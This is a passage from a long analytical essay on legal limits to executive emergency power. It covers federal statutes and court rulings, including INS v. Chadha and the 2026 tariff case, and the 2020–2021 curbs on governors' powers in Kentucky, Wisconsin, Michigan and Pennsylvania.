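They also took away rather little. The bill repealed a power that was due to expire on April 30 anyway (New York State Senate, 2021). It let Cuomo keep extending existing public health directives, 30 days at a time, for as long as the state of emergency lasted. He had to give five days' notice, except in urgent cases, and answer legislators' comments before extending a directive a second time. Every Republican senator voted against the bill. In *Senate Republicans Blast Sham “Repeal” Of Cuomo’s Emergency Powers*, their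 leader, Ortt (2021), objected that it let the governor keep extending and modifying his mandates.

The lasting change was a clause allowing the legislature to end any state disaster emergency by resolution, but Cuomo kept his older powers. Two weeks after he lifted the COVID-19 emergency that summer, he declared another over gun violence and, as Boucek and colleagues complain, directed more than $138 million to crime and jobs programs without legislative input.

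New York therefore shows that Democrats could find the argument persuasive, or at least useful, against a Democratic governor. But it is the only state on Schwab's list with a Democratic legislature, so it isn't enough to establish that the movement was bipartisan. Republican lawmakers also limited governors of their own party. In Idaho, for example, they set a 60-day limit on declarations after Governor Brad Little had renewed his ten times.

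## The case that legal limits on emergency power do not last

Some writers argue that crises enlarge executive power over time, whatever limits legislatures pass afterwards. They doubt an assumption shared by supporters and opponents of the 2021 laws, that a limit on emergency power will hold once a legislature enacts it. Most of their evidence concerns the presidency, whose emergency powers Congress tried to limit in the 1970s, roughly as states limited those of their own executives after COVID-19.

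### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of the argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how American government grew through two world wars and the Depression. In a crisis the public demands action and the government takes on new tasks. Officials favour measures whose costs are hard to see, such as conscription and price controls, over taxes that would pay for the same ends openly. When the crisis passes, the government gives up many of its new powers but still has more power than it would have had without the crisis, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet.

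He gave several reasons why some of the growth remains. New agencies and the groups they serve lobby to keep their programs. Courts have upheld the measures, so later governments can cite the rulings. Above all, people who have lived under the controls come to think of them as normal. Governments can also use old statutes for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks.

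Michael McConnell, a law professor and former federal judge, applies a similar argument to this century in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*. He thinks the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic each left the White House more dominant. Every president since George W. Bush has renewed the emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks.

The usual objection to Higgs is that government might have grown anyway. Congress created Medicare, one of the largest federal programs, in the prosperous year of 1965, and nobody can observe how large the government would be without the Depression or the world wars. Presidents also do not always seek more power in a crisis. Although President Trump called his authority "total," Goitein (2020), in *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined*, criticizes him for doing too little, too late with the powers that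 could have slowed COVID-19.

The state laws of 2021 are also hard to reconcile with Higgs's ratchet theory, since the governors of Pennsylvania and Kentucky now have less emergency authority than they had before the pandemic. Higgs could reply that his claim concerns government as a whole, and that he never expected every wartime power to survive. That is fair, but then the ratchet theory cannot be used to predict which powers will outlast a crisis and which ones legislatures will take back.

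### Posner and Vermeule

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue that statutes cannot do much to bind a modern president. Congress cannot foresee the next crisis, so it delegates power in vague terms. Once the crisis comes, Congress knows less than the president and acts more slowly. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government while the danger lasts, and by the time they are willing to, the measures have often served their purpose.

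Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains a president, and does so better than law, because he needs public support and has to persuade people that he is acting in good faith. A president who expects a measure to lose him an election or his party's support will drop it, even if the statute allows it.

The law professor Richard Pildes objected, in a 2012 review of the book, that law and politics are hard to separate in this way. Measures are unpopular partly because people believe they are illegal, so a statute can increase opposition to an act even if no court enforces it. Presidents also behave as if they need legal authority. As McConnell points out, Bush went to Congress for authority to fight in Afghanistan and Iraq and for wider powers of surveillance. But a president with large majorities behind him has little reason not to ask, so the example does not show what Bush would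 have done if Congress had refused.

A better test of legal limits is what happened when a president wanted something that Congress had tried to prevent, as it did with three statutes in the 1970s.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto. The Vietnam War had gone on for years without a declaration of war, and members had recently learned that Nixon had bombed Cambodia in secret. Under the resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress authorizes the operation. The law also let Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president.

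Presidents have since sent Congress more than a hundred reports. But the 60-day limit runs from a report that forces have entered hostilities, and presidents have nearly always worded their reports to avoid conceding that. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air strikes in Libya past the deadline, arguing that intermittent strikes with no American troops on the ground were not "hostilities". In 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed.

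This record favours Posner and Vermeule, but the resolution's deadline may be one reason most operations that Congress did not authorize have been short. The resolution's effect is hard to isolate because presidents also have other reasons to avoid long wars.

### The National Emergencies Act and *Chadha*

The Senate committee that catalogued the president's emergency powers in 1973 also found that four declared emergencies were still in effect. The oldest was Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, followed by Truman's from the Korean War and two that Nixon had declared. A president could therefore use emergency statutes without declaring a new emergency. Goitein, quoted in Little's article for the History channel, says Congress acted when it did because the bombing of Cambodia, the Watergate scandal and the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups were all coming to light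 at once.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the president's powers under the four existing emergencies and set rules for new ones. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every six months each chamber of Congress must consider whether to end it. The act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one, and he can renew a declaration without anyone's consent. The main check was therefore Congress's power to end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, a legislative veto.

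The Supreme Court removed that check in a case about one man's deportation. Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya, had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Its reasoning reached the National Emergencies Act in four steps:

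1. The House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was an act of legislation.
2. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and then go to the president, who may veto it. The House's vote had done neither.
3. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but still bypasses the president, so it fails for the same reason. In July 1983 the Court affirmed a lower court's decision against a two-chamber veto.
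4. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

A president who has just declared an emergency will normally veto a resolution to end it, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Before 1983, a bare majority in each chamber could end an emergency. Since then, a president has been able to continue one with the support of just over a third of either chamber. Governor Wolf could do the same in Pennsylvania in 2020.

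Congress can still end an emergency if the president does not veto the resolution. In 2023 it voted to end the national emergency over COVID-19, by 229 to 197 in the House and 68 to 23 in the Senate. President Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. He had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

### The border wall, 2019

President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for barriers. On February 15, 2019, he signed that law and declared a national emergency, which let the Defense Department redirect $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Goitein notes that illegal crossings were near a 40-year low at the time, and that Trump said, "I didn't need to do this, but I'd rather do it much faster."

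| Date in 2019 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | House votes to end the emergency | 245 | 182 |
| March 14 | Senate votes to end it | 59 | 41 |
| March 26 | House fails to override Trump's veto | 248 | 181 |
| September 25 | Senate votes again to end it | 54 | 41 |
| September 27 | House votes again to end it | 236 | 174 |
| October 17 | Senate fails to override a second veto | 53 | 36 |

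In 2019, the House's first attempt to override President Trump's veto of a resolution ending his border emergency failed by 38 votes. Under the National Emergencies Act as Congress wrote it in 1976, the president could not have vetoed the resolution, and the emergency would have ended on March 14, when twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting for it. Some of those Republicans may have done so because they knew a veto was coming, so the resolution might have failed if the vote had been final, though its 18-vote margin in the Senate makes that less likely.

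This was close to the worst case that the act was meant to prevent. The president used an emergency to spend money on a project that Congress had just declined to fund in full, majorities in both chambers objected twice, and the emergency continued. It ended only because voters chose a new president, Biden, who terminated it on his first day in office in 2021. Trump reinstated it on his first day back in 2025. This fits Posner and Vermeule's claim that elections restrain presidents more than statutes do.

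### How many emergencies are in force

About 48 national emergencies are now in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations made since the act, as of June 24, 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in effect, and several more had never been formally ended or renewed. President Trump declared another on August 26, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* also puts the total at 48 or more. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 in February 2021.

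Renewing national emergencies has become a formality. The oldest one still in effect dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage. Another, declared in 2003 to protect Iraqi assets, remains in effect although President Obama ended its substantive provisions in 2014. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) describes a day in November 2026 when the *Congressional Record* published four renewals. The House met for two minutes that day and the Senate for 29 seconds.

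The total exaggerates the problem because most of these emergencies support sanctions on particular foreign governments, companies or people, and have little effect on daily life in the United States. Presidents have ended more than thirty of the 91, including the emergencies over apartheid South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire, though some ended only because a new order replaced the old one. Congress has ended just one, the COVID-19 emergency.

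Domestic use of emergency powers is a more serious sign. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts presidential orders that mention an emergency but do not rest on the sanctions statute. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any other president this century had issued in four or eight years. One declared an energy emergency on the ground that the country produced too little power, although the administration was also blocking wind projects. Diamond works for an environmental law centre, and the count gives minor orders the same weight as sweeping ones. But the legal problem he identifies does not depend on the count. Nearly 100 emergency provisions have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself, and courts often refuse to review whether an emergency exists.

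### The 1977 act and the tariffs

Congress passed the sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, because presidents had stretched the Trading with the Enemy Act. A 1933 amendment had extended that wartime law to peacetime emergencies, and presidents then used old declarations for unrelated purposes. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's Korean War emergency to restrict American companies' investments abroad. In 1971 Nixon used other laws to impose a 10% surcharge on many imports, and his lawyers invoked the Trading with the Enemy Act only when importers sued.

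Congress restricted the old law to wartime and set tighter conditions for peacetime. A president must declare a new emergency for each new threat. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and come wholly or largely from abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Congress could end the emergency by concurrent resolution until *Chadha* removed that power here too.

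The conditions on declaring an emergency have restrained presidents very little. Presidents recite the required words and then impose sanctions. But for almost fifty years, no president used the act to impose a tariff. In February 2025 Trump declared that illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China were an emergency, and put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese ones. In April he declared another emergency over trade deficits and imposed a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He raised the additional rate on China from 34% to 84% within a week, and to 125% the next day.

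Congress was again unable to stop him. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, and in October it passed three more resolutions against his tariffs. The National Emergencies Act entitles members to a prompt vote on such resolutions, with deadlines in calendar days. Republican leaders in the House got around the deadlines with a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days. After an attempt to extend the block failed, the House voted on February 11, 2026, to end the Canadian emergency. The vote was 219 to 211, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

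Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs, which Congress had been unable to stop. Seven small businesses and twelve states had sued, and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) six justices agreed that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act lists nine actions a president may take, and none mentions duties. It also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it.

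The same three justices described the weakness that *Chadha* had left. If the government were right, they wrote, the president could gain the tariff power by declaring an emergency, courts could not review that declaration, and only a "veto-proof majority in Congress" could restrain the power.

### What the ruling proves

The ruling is strong evidence against the claim that statutes cannot bind a president. The tariffs were the centre of Trump's economic policy, and his lawyers told the Court that they determined whether the United States was rich or poor. Two of the justices he had appointed voted against him, and he ended the tariffs the same day. Politics alone had not ended them, since his party controlled both chambers and had protected them for a year.

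The delay still supports Posner and Vermeule's argument. Importers paid the duties for about a year while the case went through the courts, and the ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. But that section caps duties at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The power Trump had used before had no such limits, so Section 122 constrained him as a statute is supposed to.

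The emergencies themselves remained in effect. In March 2026 Trump renewed the one over trade deficits, although the Court had just ruled out the tariffs he had declared it to support. The justices had decided what the act allows a president to do in an emergency, but not whether decades-old trade deficits were an emergency.

The three statutes therefore suggest that limits on the substance of a power work better than limits that depend on Congress to vote against a president. The latter have mostly failed because the president can veto the result, whereas anyone harmed by a measure can sue to enforce a substantive limit without waiting for Congress. But a legislature can lift substantive limits when the next crisis comes, as Congress did in 2020 when it suspended its ban on Treasury guarantees for money market funds.

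Congress could also reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless both chambers vote to continue it. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because the declaration would expire under a law that a president had already signed or Congress had passed over his veto. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a 30-day version in 2019. A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. Lee's bill exempted emergencies that rest only on the 1977 act, so it would not have affected most sanctions or the tariffs of 2025. In April 2025, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Trade Review Act, which would have ended new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress approved them. The White House threatened to veto it.

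The ruling did not prompt Congress to rewrite the statutes. Diamond thought in April 2026 that reform was nearly impossible for the next three years, because Trump would veto any bill that reduced his powers. Somin was still calling for reform that November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want emergency powers to expire quickly unless Congress approves them, and want courts to review their use more closely, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). A president can veto changes to the emergency statutes just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency, so Congress needs either two-thirds of both chambers or a president willing to sign away some of his own power, as Gerald Ford did in 1976.

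## How governors lost authority in Kentucky, Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania

State legislatures have more ways around an executive's veto than Congress has. In 2020 and 2021, opponents of four governors used a different one in each state. Kentucky's legislature can override a veto with a simple majority of each chamber. Wisconsin's can end an emergency by joint resolution, without the governor's signature, and it also went to court. Michigan's can adopt a bill that voters have proposed by petition, and the governor cannot veto it. Pennsylvania's put constitutional amendments on the ballot. All four governors lost authority, some far more than others. Some rulings cancelled an order that had only days left, while other changes bind every later governor.

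### Kentucky

Governor Andy Beshear declared an emergency on March 6, 2020, under chapter 39A of Kentucky's statutes. Lawmakers at first supported him, passing a bill later that month that recognized the emergency and let them decide at their next regular session whether it was over. That session did not begin until January 2021, and only the governor could call them back sooner.

In June, a racetrack, a café and a childcare center in northern Kentucky sued. The racetrack complained that it could not seat spectators in an outdoor grandstand, while restaurants could fill a third of their capacity indoors. Daniel Cameron, the state's attorney general, joined the case. Louisville Public Media (2020) reported that he widened it to ask whether Beshear could issue any emergency orders.

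On November 12, 2020, the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled for the governor without dissent in *Beshear v. Acree*. It rejected three arguments that would each have undone Beshear's whole pandemic response. The plaintiffs had argued that he had not validly declared an emergency, that chapter 39A gave him lawmaking power without adequate standards, and that he should have used the ordinary procedure for regulations. Justice Lisabeth Hughes wrote that the state constitution, which provides for a part-time legislature that cannot convene itself, "tilts toward emergency powers in the executive branch." Even if some of these powers were legislative, she added, the statute had enough standards and safeguards to make the delegation lawful. The plaintiffs won only on a distancing rule for entertainment venues, which had made no exception for people from the same household and was no longer in effect.

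Hughes also listed the checks that remained on a governor, and one of them was the legislature's freedom to amend or revoke the emergency statute. Lawmakers began to use it less than three months later, with four measures:

- House Bill 1 let businesses, schools and other listed groups stay open in any epidemic if they followed either federal or state guidance, whichever was less strict.
- Senate Bill 1 ended a declared emergency after 30 days unless the legislature extended it. It also required the attorney general's written approval before a governor could suspend a statute.
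- Senate Bill 2 limited emergency regulations, including health officials' rules on quarantine and gatherings.
- House Joint Resolution 77 ended the mask order and some other measures, and extended many of the rest by 30 to 90 days.

Beshear vetoed three bills and a resolution, and the legislature overrode each veto. He sued in February 2021, after the bills had become law. A trial judge blocked the bills on March 3 and the resolution in April, after lawmakers had overridden that veto too.

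On August 21, 2021, the Kentucky Supreme Court unanimously ordered the judge in *Cameron v. Beshear* to lift the block on the laws. Justice Laurance VanMeter's lead opinion left the governor with much less power than *Acree* had, holding that he has "no implied or inherent emergency powers beyond that given him by the legislature." If that is right, the legislature may cut those powers as far as it likes. Hughes, joined by the chief justice, agreed that the trial judge should not have blocked the laws wholesale, but she pointed out that *Acree* had not placed all emergency power in the legislature.

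The court upheld the attorney general's veto over the governor's suspension of statutes. Kentucky's bill of rights reserves the power to suspend laws to the legislature "or its authority," so lawmakers could divide that power between two elected officials. But the justices did not decide whether the 30-day limit was constitutional, because the two sides had not argued the point properly. Cameron had claimed only that there was no real dispute for a court to settle.

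Hughes thought the limit raised a serious problem. She called it a "kill switch" because a governor whose emergency runs out between sessions must either call lawmakers back or give up his powers. The constitution leaves the decision to call a special session to the governor, and she knew of no earlier Kentucky law that forced him into it. VanMeter was less troubled, noting that lawmakers had just extended some measures by 90 days, so a governor would not necessarily need their approval every month.

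Louisville Public Media (2021) called the ruling mixed and pointed out that the court had described the laws as "lawfully passed" without ruling on whether they were constitutional. A bill can follow the correct procedure and still exceed the legislature's powers. Even so, the limit was now in force. Beshear called a special session two weeks later, and lawmakers decided which of his emergency measures would continue. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), they extended the emergency and more than 60 other orders and actions to January 15, 2022, with his approval, but cancelled his mask rules for schools and childcare over his veto.

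In the litigation that followed, the state's highest court never finally decided whether the laws were valid. In a companion case, the Kentucky Supreme Court (2021) found the injunction dispute moot and sent the remaining claims back to the trial court. In *Stivers v. Beshear* (2022), decided on December 29, the court held unanimously that Beshear could not sue legislative leaders for passing the 2021 laws. Kentucky's constitution protects legislators from being questioned elsewhere for "any speech or debate," and the justices held that this covers voting for a bill, even an unconstitutional one. They suggested that Beshear could instead test the laws by issuing a regulation that lasted more than 30 days, then either enforcing it against someone who refused to comply or waiting for someone to sue him.

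The Kentucky Supreme Court decided only whom the governor could sue. The 30-day limit remains in force because no court order now blocks it, not because the justices upheld it. Robert Stivers, the Senate president, said the ruling sent a message that the governor has "defined and limited powers." The headline of the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky Supreme Court rejects Beshear’s claim that legislature wrongly curbed his emergency powers* (2022) also gives the impression that the court ruled on those powers.

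### Wisconsin

The dispute in Wisconsin began with the health department's powers. Governor Tony Evers declared an emergency on March 12, 2020, but under state law it could last only 60 days without the legislature's consent. On April 16 his health secretary-designee, Andrea Palm, issued Emergency Order 28, which extended the state's stay-at-home rules until May 26. The order relied on the department's standing powers over communicable disease, which have no 60-day limit, rather than on the governor's declaration. It closed businesses that Palm did not consider essential, and people who disobeyed it faced up to 30 days in jail.

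The legislature went directly to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the court struck the order down on May 13 by four votes to three, with the majority giving two independent reasons.

One reason was procedural. A Wisconsin agency must follow set steps to make a "rule," which by statute includes a "general order of general application." Palm argued that Order 28 was not of general application because it responded to a specific, temporary situation. The court instead applied a 1979 decision about flood-plain zoning, under which an order is general if it covers a class of people that new members can join. Order 28 met that test because it covered everyone in Wisconsin, including anyone who later entered the state. Palm had not followed the rulemaking steps, so nobody had to obey the order and breaking it could not be a crime.

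Those steps make it harder, but not impossible, to respond to an outbreak with an emergency rule. Henning and Grosz (2020), two of the legislature's staff attorneys, write in their summary *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* that issuing an emergency rule takes at least about two weeks. Such a rule lasts 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it. In 2020 a committee could also suspend a rule at any time, so the *Palm* ruling exposed the department to a veto by a handful of legislators. Wisconsin's Supreme Court removed that threat in 2025 when it ruled against committee vetoes.

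The majority also held that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority. A Wisconsin statute allows the department to take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases," which Palm read as covering a lockdown. The majority read it more narrowly, partly because a 2011 law forbids agencies to enforce requirements that no statute or properly made rule explicitly permits. It held that the department could quarantine people who were infected or suspected of being infected, but not the whole population, and that the statute did not let it close businesses. The court left school closures in place.

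This loss is more serious because a secretary can fix a procedural mistake by starting again, but would probably still lack the power to confine everyone at home even after following every step. The majority chose not to define exactly how far the department's powers extend.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, a conservative who dissented from the 2020 ruling, thought the order was not a rule, because it would have no force once the outbreak ended. In October 2020 Palm issued another order, which limited indoor gatherings to a quarter of a building's capacity, or to ten people where a building had no stated capacity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in April 2021 that this order was also an invalid rule. Hagedorn supplied the fourth vote, treating the earlier decision as binding.

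The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling against Order 28, the state's Safer at Home order, did not stop local governments. Dane County, which includes Madison, soon adopted the order's language. A note from the law firm Axley, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*, warned that similar objections might apply to local orders. But in 2022 the court upheld the county health officer's authority, again by four to three.

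The court considered Evers's own powers in another case. His first declaration expired in May 2020, and the legislature did not extend it. He declared a new emergency over the same virus in July and another in September, and he kept issuing them as each ran out. Jeré Fabick sued as a taxpayer, which he could do because the state was spending money on National Guard troops deployed under the declarations.

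Evers's lawyers argued that the 60-day limit allowed repeated declarations, since the legislature could revoke any of them. In February 2021, while the case was pending, the legislature revoked one, and Evers declared another the same day, citing the possible loss of federal food aid. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him by four votes to three on March 31, in *Fabick v. Evers* (2021). Justice Hagedorn's majority opinion reasoned that if a governor could renew an emergency by describing slightly different conditions, neither the time limit nor the legislature's power to revoke would limit the governor. The dissenters would have permitted a new declaration when the facts had changed.

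The legislature set this limit before COVID-19. In the 1950s, a Wisconsin governor who declared an emergency over an act of war had to call the legislature into session. In 1959 lawmakers replaced that duty with limits of 60 days for enemy action and 30 days for other disasters. In 2002 they copied much of the model health emergency act that followed the anthrax attacks, but left out its clause letting a governor renew a declaration every 30 days. That history supports Hagedorn's reading that Evers lost no power the legislature had ever given him.

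A later governor can still declare an emergency over a different disease, but a virus that nearly disappears and then returns is harder to judge. Hagedorn acknowledged that courts might find it difficult to say when a threat is new, but he thought COVID-19 had never gone away. The legislature's power to revoke a declaration by joint resolution may also be less secure than it was in 2021, because it bypasses the governor, and the 2025 decision rejected committee vetoes for that reason.

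### Michigan

Michigan had two emergency statutes in 2020. Under the Emergency Management Act of 1976, a declaration lapses after 28 days unless both chambers extend it. The Emergency Powers of the Governor Act, which lawmakers passed in 1945, two years after a deadly riot in Detroit, had no time limit. Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on both. The legislature extended her emergency once, to April 30, 2020, and then refused to extend it again. Whitmer ended the declaration under the 1976 act, immediately made a new one, and also continued the emergency under the 1945 act.

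Three medical practices and a patient sued in federal court over a Michigan order that had stopped nonessential procedures. The judge first asked the Michigan Supreme Court to explain the state's law, and it answered on October 2, 2020, in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*.

Foley & Lardner's *Michigan Supreme Court Sets Limits on Emergency Powers of Governor* explains that all seven justices agreed Whitmer could not escape the 1976 act's 28-day limit by ending an emergency and declaring it again. Wisconsin's court cited this part of the ruling when it decided *Fabick*.

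The justices split four to three over the 1945 act, which let a governor issue whatever reasonable orders she considered necessary to protect life and property or to bring an emergency under control. Justice Stephen Markman applied the nondelegation doctrine, reasoning that a legislature may let the executive fill in the details of a policy, but must give more precise instructions as the power it grants gets wider. The 1945 act covered almost any subject on which the legislature could make law, and Whitmer had used it to regulate work, travel, schooling and social life. The power also lasted until the governor decided that the emergency was over. The act's only instructions were the words "reasonable" and "necessary," which gave no guidance on how to weigh lives against livelihoods. Markman concluded that the legislature had delegated its lawmaking power and that the whole act was invalid.

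Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, writing for the dissenters, replied that courts had accepted equally general standards for decades. She thought the act was as specific as its subject allowed, since nobody can write precise instructions for an unknown emergency. Justice David Viviano, who was in the majority, would have preferred to rule on the narrower ground that the act did not cover epidemics.

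*One Virus Two Results*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, contrasts the Michigan decision with *Acree*, which rejected a similar challenge in Kentucky 41 days later. Differences between the states' laws and legislatures partly explain the results. Kentucky's chapter 39A is long and detailed, while Michigan's act was short. Kentucky's lawmakers had endorsed the governor's use of chapter 39A in March 2020, whereas Michigan's had voted not to continue the emergency. Michigan also has a full-time legislature, so its court had less reason to worry that nobody could act if the governor did not. The judges also differed in how much discretion they thought an emergency statute could safely give.

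The ruling's practical effect was limited at first. ICLE (2020), a Michigan institute that trains lawyers, explained that the ruling answered a federal judge's question and did not by itself cancel any order. Whitmer asked for time until October 30. ICLE reported that the court refused on October 12 and also ruled for the legislature in a separate lawsuit. By then the state health department had reissued many of the restrictions, including mask requirements and limits on gatherings, under the Public Health Code of 1978, which the decision did not address.

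Meanwhile a campaign called Unlock Michigan was collecting signatures to repeal the 1945 act. It needed about 340,000 and submitted more than 500,000. Under Michigan's constitution, such a proposal goes to the legislature, which has 40 session days to adopt it. If lawmakers adopt it, it becomes law without the governor's signature; otherwise it goes to the voters. In July 2021 the Senate adopted the repeal by 20 votes to 15 and the House by 60 to 48.

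Michigan never held a statewide vote on the 1945 act, although people sometimes describe its repeal as a referendum. If voters had approved the initiative at the polls, the legislature would need three-quarters of each chamber to change it. Because lawmakers adopted it themselves, a later legislature could restore emergency powers with ordinary majorities and the governor's signature. The petition signatures came from well under a tenth of the state's population, so they don't show what most voters wanted.

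The repeal prevented the court from later reviving the act it had struck down. The court had been divided, and its membership changed in January 2021, when Markman retired, so a new majority could have overruled the decision. If a future legislature passes a replacement, it will have to include clearer standards unless the court changes its mind about delegation.

### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's emergency statute let the legislature end a disaster emergency "at any time" by concurrent resolution, after which the governor had to issue an order ending it. Both chambers passed such a resolution on June 9, 2020. Their leaders said it did not need the governor's signature, and they went to court when Governor Tom Wolf did not comply.

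The state's Supreme Court ruled for Wolf on July 1 in *Wolf v. Scarnati*. Justice David Wecht's majority opinion relied on a clause in the state constitution that sends almost every resolution requiring both chambers' agreement to the governor. The clause exempts adjournment, and the court recognized a few other exceptions, such as resolutions proposing constitutional amendments, but none covered a resolution that would change the law for the whole state. The court left the emergency statute in place but read it as requiring lawmakers to send their resolution to the governor, so the resolution had no effect until they did. Wolf then vetoed it. Chief Justice Thomas Saylor and Justice Sallie Mundy dissented.

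The court stressed that it was not judging whether Wolf's policies were wise. It had already upheld his business closures that April.

Lawmakers responded by changing the clause on which the court had based its decision. They approved the amendments in two successive legislatures, as the constitution requires, and put them to voters on May 18, 2021. One amendment allows a simple majority of both chambers to end or extend a disaster emergency without sending the resolution to the governor. The other ends every declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and bars the governor from issuing a new one on substantially similar facts without the legislature's approval. Voters approved each amendment by about 52% to 48%.

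The first of Pennsylvania's two amendments reversed *Wolf v. Scarnati* and gave lawmakers the check they thought they already had. With that amendment alone, an emergency would have continued until a majority voted to stop it. The 21-day limit goes further, because the governor's powers now end if lawmakers do nothing. Lawmakers may also extend a declaration in part, for example by keeping the governor's power to buy supplies while ending other measures. Schwab calls the use of a constitutional amendment the most extreme form of the backlash. That is fair in the sense that the change is hard to undo, but the first amendment alone would have been a modest reform.

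The legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency on June 10, three weeks after the vote. At the end of August the acting health secretary, Alison Beam, ordered masks in schools under an older disease-control law. In December the state's Supreme Court struck that order down too, because no existing regulation allowed it and Beam had not followed the procedure for making a new one. As in Wisconsin, when officials turned from emergency powers to ordinary health powers, courts expected them to follow ordinary procedures.

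### Votes on whether legislatures could convene themselves

A short time limit is harsher in a state where lawmakers cannot meet unless the governor calls them. Three states voted on that problem in November 2022:

| State | Who could have called a special session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | The leaders of both chambers, for up to 12 days a year | Rejected, about 54% to 46% |
| Arkansas | The leaders of both chambers, or two-thirds of the members of each | Rejected, about 61% to 39% |
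| Idaho | 60% of the members of each chamber | Approved, about 52% to 48% |

Voters in two conservative states refused to let lawmakers meet more often, which complicates any claim that the public wanted power to move from governors to legislatures. But neither defeat gave a governor any power back, and neither measure was limited to emergencies. Kentucky's would also have loosened the dates by which regular sessions must end, so a voter could have rejected it out of dislike for a busier legislature and still approved of the 30-day limit.

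Kentucky voters rejected an amendment that would have let lawmakers reconvene on their own to extend an emergency or interfere with it. The vote left in place the arrangement that had worried Hughes.

Indiana's legislature tried to get the same power without asking voters. In 2021 it passed a law, over Governor Eric Holcomb's veto, that let its leaders call an emergency session. Holcomb, a Republican like most of the lawmakers, sued. In June 2022 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down because Indiana's constitution gives the power to call special sessions to the governor alone.

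### What later governors inherited

The orders that courts cancelled were often close to expiring. Wisconsin's stay-at-home order had 13 days left when the court struck it down, and Evers's last declaration had less than a week left. *Acree* voided part of one order that was no longer in effect. Without its other effects, the litigation would have taken very little authority from these governors.

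Wisconsin's statutes did not change, but the state supreme court's rulings limit every later governor to a single 60-day declaration for each public health emergency unless lawmakers extend it, and leave the health department with no clear power to order a general lockdown. The court could overrule itself, or the legislature could grant the power explicitly. Michigan's governor can no longer use the 1945 act, and under the 1976 act needs the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. Kentucky's governor can act alone for 30 days, but cannot close a business that follows federal guidance in an epidemic. Those limits are statutory, so a simple majority of lawmakers could reverse them. Pennsylvania's governor can act alone for 21 days, and only another constitutional amendment can change this.

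All four governors can still act on the first day of a new emergency. Beyond a few weeks, or two months in Wisconsin, they need the legislature's agreement. Ten other states set the following deadlines:

| State | How long a declaration lasts | Who can extend it | What changed after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 15 days | The legislature, or a council of its leaders between sessions | The council gained its role in 2021; the 15-day limit is older |
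| Utah | 30 days | The legislature | The limit is older |
| Idaho | 60 days | The legislature | New limit in 2021 |
| West Virginia | 60 days | The legislature | New limit in 2023 |
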